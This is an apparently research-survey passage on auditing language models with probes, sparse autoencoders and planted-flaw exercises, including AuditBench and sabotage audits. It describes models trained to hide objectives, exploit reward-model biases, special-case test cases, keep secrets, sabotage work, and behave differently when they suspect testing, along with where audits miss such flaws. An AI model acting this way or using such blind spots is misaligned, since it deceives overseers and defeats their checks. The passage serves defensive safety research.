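Probes are a useful standard for judging dictionaries, but a probe learns only to predict its labels, which may not match the concept the researcher had in mind. The probe for AI-written text, for example, partly detected final punctuation.

A powerful probe may also compute something that the model itself does not represent. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, by Hewitt and Liang, addresses this problem. The 2019 paper compares probes to craftspeople, whose work depends on their skill as well as their materials. Its control tasks measure the skill. For a probe that identifies parts of speech, the control task gives every distinct word a random tag, so that "cat" might always count as a verb. The model has no reason to represent these tags, so a probe that predicts them must have learned them itself. The measure is

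selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 97 percent on the real task and 92 percent on the control task has a selectivity of 5 points. One that scores 96 and 70 percent has a selectivity of 26 points and is better evidence about the model. On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

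Control tasks can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the model. The probe scored 74 percent on the control task, which made it look the least selective of the probes, but another test in the same paper indicated the opposite. One possible reason is that activations identify the word, which is enough to look up the word's random tag. A high control score may therefore partly reflect information in the activations.

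The right control depends on the shortcut the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Transplants from early positions succeeded more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control, with an average AUC gain of 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

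A probe may fail because it is too weak, as linear probes were for binding and onion codes. Lee and colleagues distinguish whether information is present, whether a linear probe can read it, and how complex a decoder must be to extract it. An auditor whose linear probe fails should try a more powerful one, together with a control task.

Even a selective and accurate probe may read information that the model never uses, such as leftovers from earlier processing, an example given by Barez and colleagues. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), probes could often recover which category a word belonged to in Qwen3 14B, but changing the activation along the probes' directions only weakly affected the model's word predictions.

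Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used a dictionary to examine a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B, which had been told to answer factual questions deceptively. They ranked the dictionary's features by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would give fewer than one.

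Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answer in 13 to 27 percent of cases, depending on the number removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6 percent of answers, and removing random features changed 1 percent. Part of this difference comes from the method, because the shared features were selected partly for their influence on the answer. The gap shrank to 12.2 against 8.5 percent when the team chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other.

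In a test on 800 statements, the intervention changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", regardless of whether the statements were true. A developer who used it to correct deception would mostly have made the model say "False" more often, without making it more honest.

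## Audits with planted flaws and the value of finding nothing

Labelled tasks measure how well a tool represents a concept that the researcher has already named, but an auditor usually doesn't know which concept to look for. To imitate this, researchers train a flaw into a model, give the model to investigators who don't know what the flaw is, and check whether they find it. Because the researchers know the answer, they can count misses as well as discoveries. But planted flaws are limited to those that somebody thought of, and they may leave clearer traces than flaws that arise by accident.

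### Shortcuts in image classifiers

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in classifiers of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a classifier as flawed if adding the shortcut to images it had placed in other classes moved more than 85 percent of them into that class.

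They tested three kinds of explanation: feature attribution, TCAV, and training-point ranking, which lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

When the researchers tested for the right shortcut, attribution and TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but did poorly on the blur. Attribution maps also tended to highlight the tag in classifiers that did not rely on it, which would give an auditor false alarms.

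To simulate an auditor who does not suspect the shortcut, the researchers applied explanation methods to a flawed and a normal classifier, using images without the shortcut. TCAV's scores for the ordinary concepts did not differ significantly between the two. In the tag experiments, three of the four attribution methods produced maps that were only weakly similar across the two classifiers (0.32 to 0.42, where identical maps score 1), which indicated that the classifiers differed. But an auditor rarely has a normal classifier for comparison, and no map can highlight a tag that is not in the image.

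In a user study, 200 participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. The researchers warned some of them about possible shortcuts. Warned participants gave the flawed classifier a median rating of 2 with TCAV, 3 with the other explanations and 4 with no explanation. Unwarned participants gave it a median rating of 3 with any explanation and 4 with none. Explanations seem to have made the unwarned participants more hesitant, but did not lead them to reject the classifier.

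ACE or one of its successors could return a cluster of tags that nobody had suspected if it were run on images that contain the tag. But the user studies of ACE and CRAFT tested whether people understood the concepts or could predict the classifier's answers, so they don't show whether the newer tools would have helped the unwarned group. Hesse and colleagues' skin-lesion experiment showed that a classifier can also use the absence of a shortcut as evidence, which the 2022 study did not test.

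### A chatbot with a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues asked four teams to investigate a language model with a hidden objective. The model exploited flaws in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. It had learned from fictional documents that reward models have 52 biases, such as giving higher scores to answers that recommend films. Further training taught it to exploit these biases and hide this. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

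The methods in the exercise included behavioural tests, analysis of the training data and SAEs. The SAE's training data included the documents about the biases, an advantage that an auditor may not have. Auditors could also find clues without looking inside the model. When Marks and colleagues had the model continue a text about an assistant's strange behaviour, 11.4 percent of the samples revealed something about the biases, so 20 samples would have a 91 percent chance of containing at least one clue. The exercise therefore shows that SAEs can contribute to a successful audit, but not that they were necessary for this one.

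Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Their version resisted questioning better than the original, and having it continue a text no longer revealed its objective. They then applied an existing SAE that had not been trained on this model or its documents. One of the 20 features most active at the start of the assistant's answers was also active on the documents describing the biases and wherever the model applied a bias, for example by adding needless decimal places or encouraging the user to vote.

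In the original Llama, however, this feature activates mainly on technical content such as chemistry. An auditor relying on a label from that model would probably mistake it for a feature for scientific terms. The researchers recognised the pattern because they knew what they had planted, and they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't know this.

### Fourteen hidden behaviours

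Human teams can investigate a model only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *AuditBench* therefore uses an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, to investigate. The benchmark's 56 models cover 14 hidden behaviours, with two ways of training each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess it. The agent chats with a model, usually with one additional tool, and then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

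With chat alone, one of the ten guesses was right in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent by having a second AI write many varied openings for the model to continue. SAEs brought little benefit overall, though they helped with one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation. In one version of the model with this behaviour, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with an SAE, and 15 with the tool that generated varied openings. The SAE helped because its features led the agent to questions about AI policy.

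A useful feature did not always lead to a discovery. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers only for the test cases. The SAE returned a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding.

These results are weak evidence about which concepts a dictionary can express. The SAE tool used 50 fixed, general prompts, so it could easily miss a behaviour that needs a particular trigger. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally, and none of the tools that read internal activations helped expose it. The SAE tool also discarded positions where the active features had no common theme. This removed noise, but may also have removed fragmented concepts, whose pieces can look unrelated.

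A concept may also be missing from the activations an auditor examines because the model isn't using it at that moment. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to keep a secret word, to follow an encoded instruction without revealing it, or to answer as if they knew the user's gender while denying that they did. When someone asked about the secret directly, the model could refuse without using it, so the secret was often missing from the activations during the refusal. SAE features helped a smaller model guess the secrets, but forcing the trained model to begin its answer with words such as "My secret is" helped more.

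Their first draft also made internal tools look too good. Two of the models were trained on data that contained little except the secret, which biased their activations towards it. The researchers corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated chat. *AuditBench* has a similar limitation, because narrow training may be easier to detect than a flaw that develops gradually.

### Subtracting what other models share

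A dictionary of an ordinary model contains thousands of harmless features, and a suspicious one is easy to overlook among them. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, try to remove the harmless ones first. They train one dictionary on four reference models together, which gives a shared code z for each position of a text. They then fit a matrix D that predicts the audited model's activation h from z, and compute what is left:

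r = h − Dz

A second SAE is trained only on r to find features that the reference models do not account for. If h is (2, 1) and the shared features explain (2, 0), then r, the part left to explain, is (0, 1).

Wu and Che planted three objectives in versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B: promoting an invented dessert brand, defending Ptolemy's astronomy, and advocating the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They ranked features by how much more active they were on transcripts that showed the objective than on control transcripts, and a feature for the planted objective came first on average. On Mistral, the best relevant feature had an average rank of 12 in an ordinary SAE and 9 in a crosscoder. Steering the model away from the top six features during generation reduced the planted behaviour from 100 percent of answers to none.

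The researchers built the transcripts around the objective they had planted, so the search was not blind. An auditor who already had such transcripts could simply read them. The difference in rank matters less than it seems, since anyone who read the first 20 features would usually find one at rank 12. The difference may also come partly from the training data. The second SAE learned from a few hundred audit transcripts, and for the dessert brand, 59 percent of its training positions came from the transcripts that showed the flaw. The ordinary SAE learned from 400 million tokens. Training an ordinary SAE on the same transcripts would show how much the subtraction contributes.

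The method also found features in Qwen that nobody had planted. On political prompts, the leftover features concerned emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and putting law and order above individual rights. Steering away from them lowered the share of answers framed around law and order from 100 to 42 percent. Wu and Che had chosen politics in advance, so the method found these features in an area they already suspected.

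An atlas can miss a flaw that all the reference models share, because the shared code then accounts for it. The second SAE also excludes the same kinds of concepts as any standard SAE.

### Which kinds of concept the flaws involved

Most of these planted flaws have a clear theme that one feature could represent, such as a hospital tag, a secret word or a dessert brand. Some of the behaviours in *AuditBench* resemble the harder kinds of concept:

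- *Relational:* One model agrees with users even when they are wrong, so the flaw lies in how its answer relates to the user's claim and the facts.
- *Absent:* One model withholds information from users who might harm animals.
- *Spread over positions:* One model becomes drastically more cheerful as a conversation goes on, and another grows increasingly defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects.

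Such behaviour does not show how the network stores its cause. The model that praises Anthropic researchers might rely on a single direction for "this user works at Anthropic", which a dictionary could represent. The model that grows more cheerful might store a running count of messages in each activation. *AuditBench* does not examine these encodings, so it does not test whether dictionaries exclude relations, absences or concepts spread over positions.

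In a direct test, researchers would plant a flaw and check how the model encodes it before searching for it. For example, they could train a model to change its answer when two names in a text carry matching binding identifiers, and confirm that no single activation contains the result of the comparison. If a dictionary search then failed while a quadratic probe succeeded, the dictionary's form would be a likely cause of the failure.

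Behavioural evidence can also be misread. In the audit of the model that became more cheerful, one tool gave the agent summaries of conversations. These described the growing enthusiasm, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

### Internal tools in system cards

Developers describe their own audits in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) covers how the model's internal representations changed during training and how Anthropic probed for its awareness of being tested. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic used SAE features, graphs of how features influence one another, and activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations.

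The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview also used SAE features and "emotion vectors", which are directions for concepts such as fear. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the card's methods, describes a single SAE trained on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model, with features such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Such a dictionary is probably more useful for explaining known bad behaviour than for finding unknown flaws.

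Peiris (2026) points out that the card does not report results from both tools together for the episodes most relevant to alignment. The emotion vectors might track internal states that drive the behaviour, or they might project a richer representation of the situation onto human emotions. In the second case, an auditor would see only part of a larger concept. Peiris suggests applying the emotion vectors to the episodes of strategic concealment, for which the card reports results only from the other tools.

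Natural language autoencoders, a newer method (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026), are trained to turn an activation into a written explanation and then rebuild the activation from that text. Researchers used the method in the audit of Opus 4.6 and checked the examples they present with independent methods. A sentence can express "the user did not mention a deadline" or "these two names belong together", which a list of features may not. But the training does not directly reward faithfulness, and the text can only describe information that the activation contains.

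Anthropic has also tested its behavioural audit on planted flaws. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, without training them to hide it, and added two harmless models to the test. A human auditor working with an automated agent identified all five correctly in under two hours, using about 2,100 transcripts per model. Only one saboteur stood out in the agent's overall reports and average scores. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual transcripts, but that evidence was lost when it combined thousands of them, much as averaging activations dilutes a rare trigger.

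### How much a clean result lowers the risk

Suppose an auditor finds nothing suspicious. How much this lowers the chance of a flaw depends on three numbers:

- p is the probability of a flaw before the search.
- s is the share of possible encodings that the tool can express, weighted by how likely each one is.
- r is the probability that the tool finds a flaw it can express.

The tool finds an existing flaw with probability sr and misses it with probability 1 − sr. If it never gives a false alarm, the probability of a clean result is p(1 − sr) + (1 − p), which simplifies to 1 − psr. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a flaw after a clean result is therefore

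p(1 − sr) / (1 − psr)

The table uses p = 20 percent and r = 90 percent. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured s.

| Share of encodings the tool can express | Probability of a flaw after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 12.1% |
| 0 | 20.0% |

If s is 0.5, even a tool that finds every flaw it can express leaves an 11.1 percent probability of a flaw after a clean search. A second, independent search with the same exclusions helps about as little, leaving 11.2 percent. A second tool that covers the other half of the encodings, also with r at 90 percent, lowers the probability to 2.4 percent. After one clean search, an auditor may therefore gain much more from a different kind of tool than from a larger dictionary.

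False alarms also weaken a clean result, because sound models pass less often. If the tool flags 30 percent of sound models, a clean result at s = 0.5 leaves a 16.4 percent probability that the model is flawed, instead of 12.1 percent.

It is also hard to estimate r. On the same artificial data, one SAE variant recovered nearly all the concepts and another almost none. In behavioural tests, r can fall when a model suspects it is being tested. GPT-6 Astra often did, and evaluators at Apollo Research said its low rates of misbehaviour therefore "do not provide substantial evidence" either way, as Transformer reported in September 2026.

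Audits with planted flaws measure the product sr only for the flaws that researchers planted, and planting just a few leaves a wide range of possible values. Treutlein and colleagues found three flaws out of three, which is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37 percent, because a tool with that rate would find all three about 5 percent of the time. Wu and Che also planted only three objectives.

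The success rates in *AuditBench* come from many more runs, but they do not directly measure the value of a clean result. The agent always makes ten guesses, so it never reports finding nothing, and every model has a planted flaw, so there is no false-alarm rate. If the true detection rate were 58 percent and there were no false alarms, a clean result would lower a 20 percent risk of a flaw to 9.5 percent.

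### What each tool can rule out

The table gives the strongest statement that a clean result supports for each tool. The statements apply only to the inputs the auditor tried.

| Tool | Strongest statement after a clean result |
|---|---|
| ACE | None of the common kinds of image piece that ACE returned for this class looks suspicious. |
| TCAV | The concept that the auditor supplied shows no consistent effect on the class score in the direction TCAV tested. |
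| Standard SAE | None of the features that the auditor read at this layer has a suspicious label or suspicious examples. |
| Crosscoder | None of the features that the auditor read, each combining several layers at one position, looks suspicious. |
| Averaged SAE | None of the features that the auditor read for whole passages looks suspicious. |
| Feature atlas | No suspicious feature appeared in the part of the activations that the reference models do not explain. |
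| Linear probe | This probe could not read the chosen concept from these activations. |
| Quadratic probe | This probe could not read the chosen relation from these pairs of activations. |
| Behavioural audit | The auditor saw no sign of the flaw in the conversations tested. |

None of these statements implies that the model lacks the concept. Statements about dictionaries depend on how many features the auditor read and how good the feature labels were. Statements about probes cover only one concept but don't depend on feature labels. An auditor who can name a concept and has examples of it should usually try a probe before relying on a dictionary search that found nothing, since dictionaries rarely did better than ordinary probes on the 113 labelled tasks.

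An auditor can support a stronger statement by testing the search itself. The auditor plants several flaws of the suspected kind in copies of the model, mixes these with unaltered copies, and gives them all to someone who doesn't know which are which. If that person finds all ten planted flaws, the detection rate for flaws like these is probably at least 74 percent, by the same calculation as for three out of three. The unaltered copies give an estimate of the false-alarm rate. The result applies to a real flaw only if the network encodes it similarly to the planted ones.
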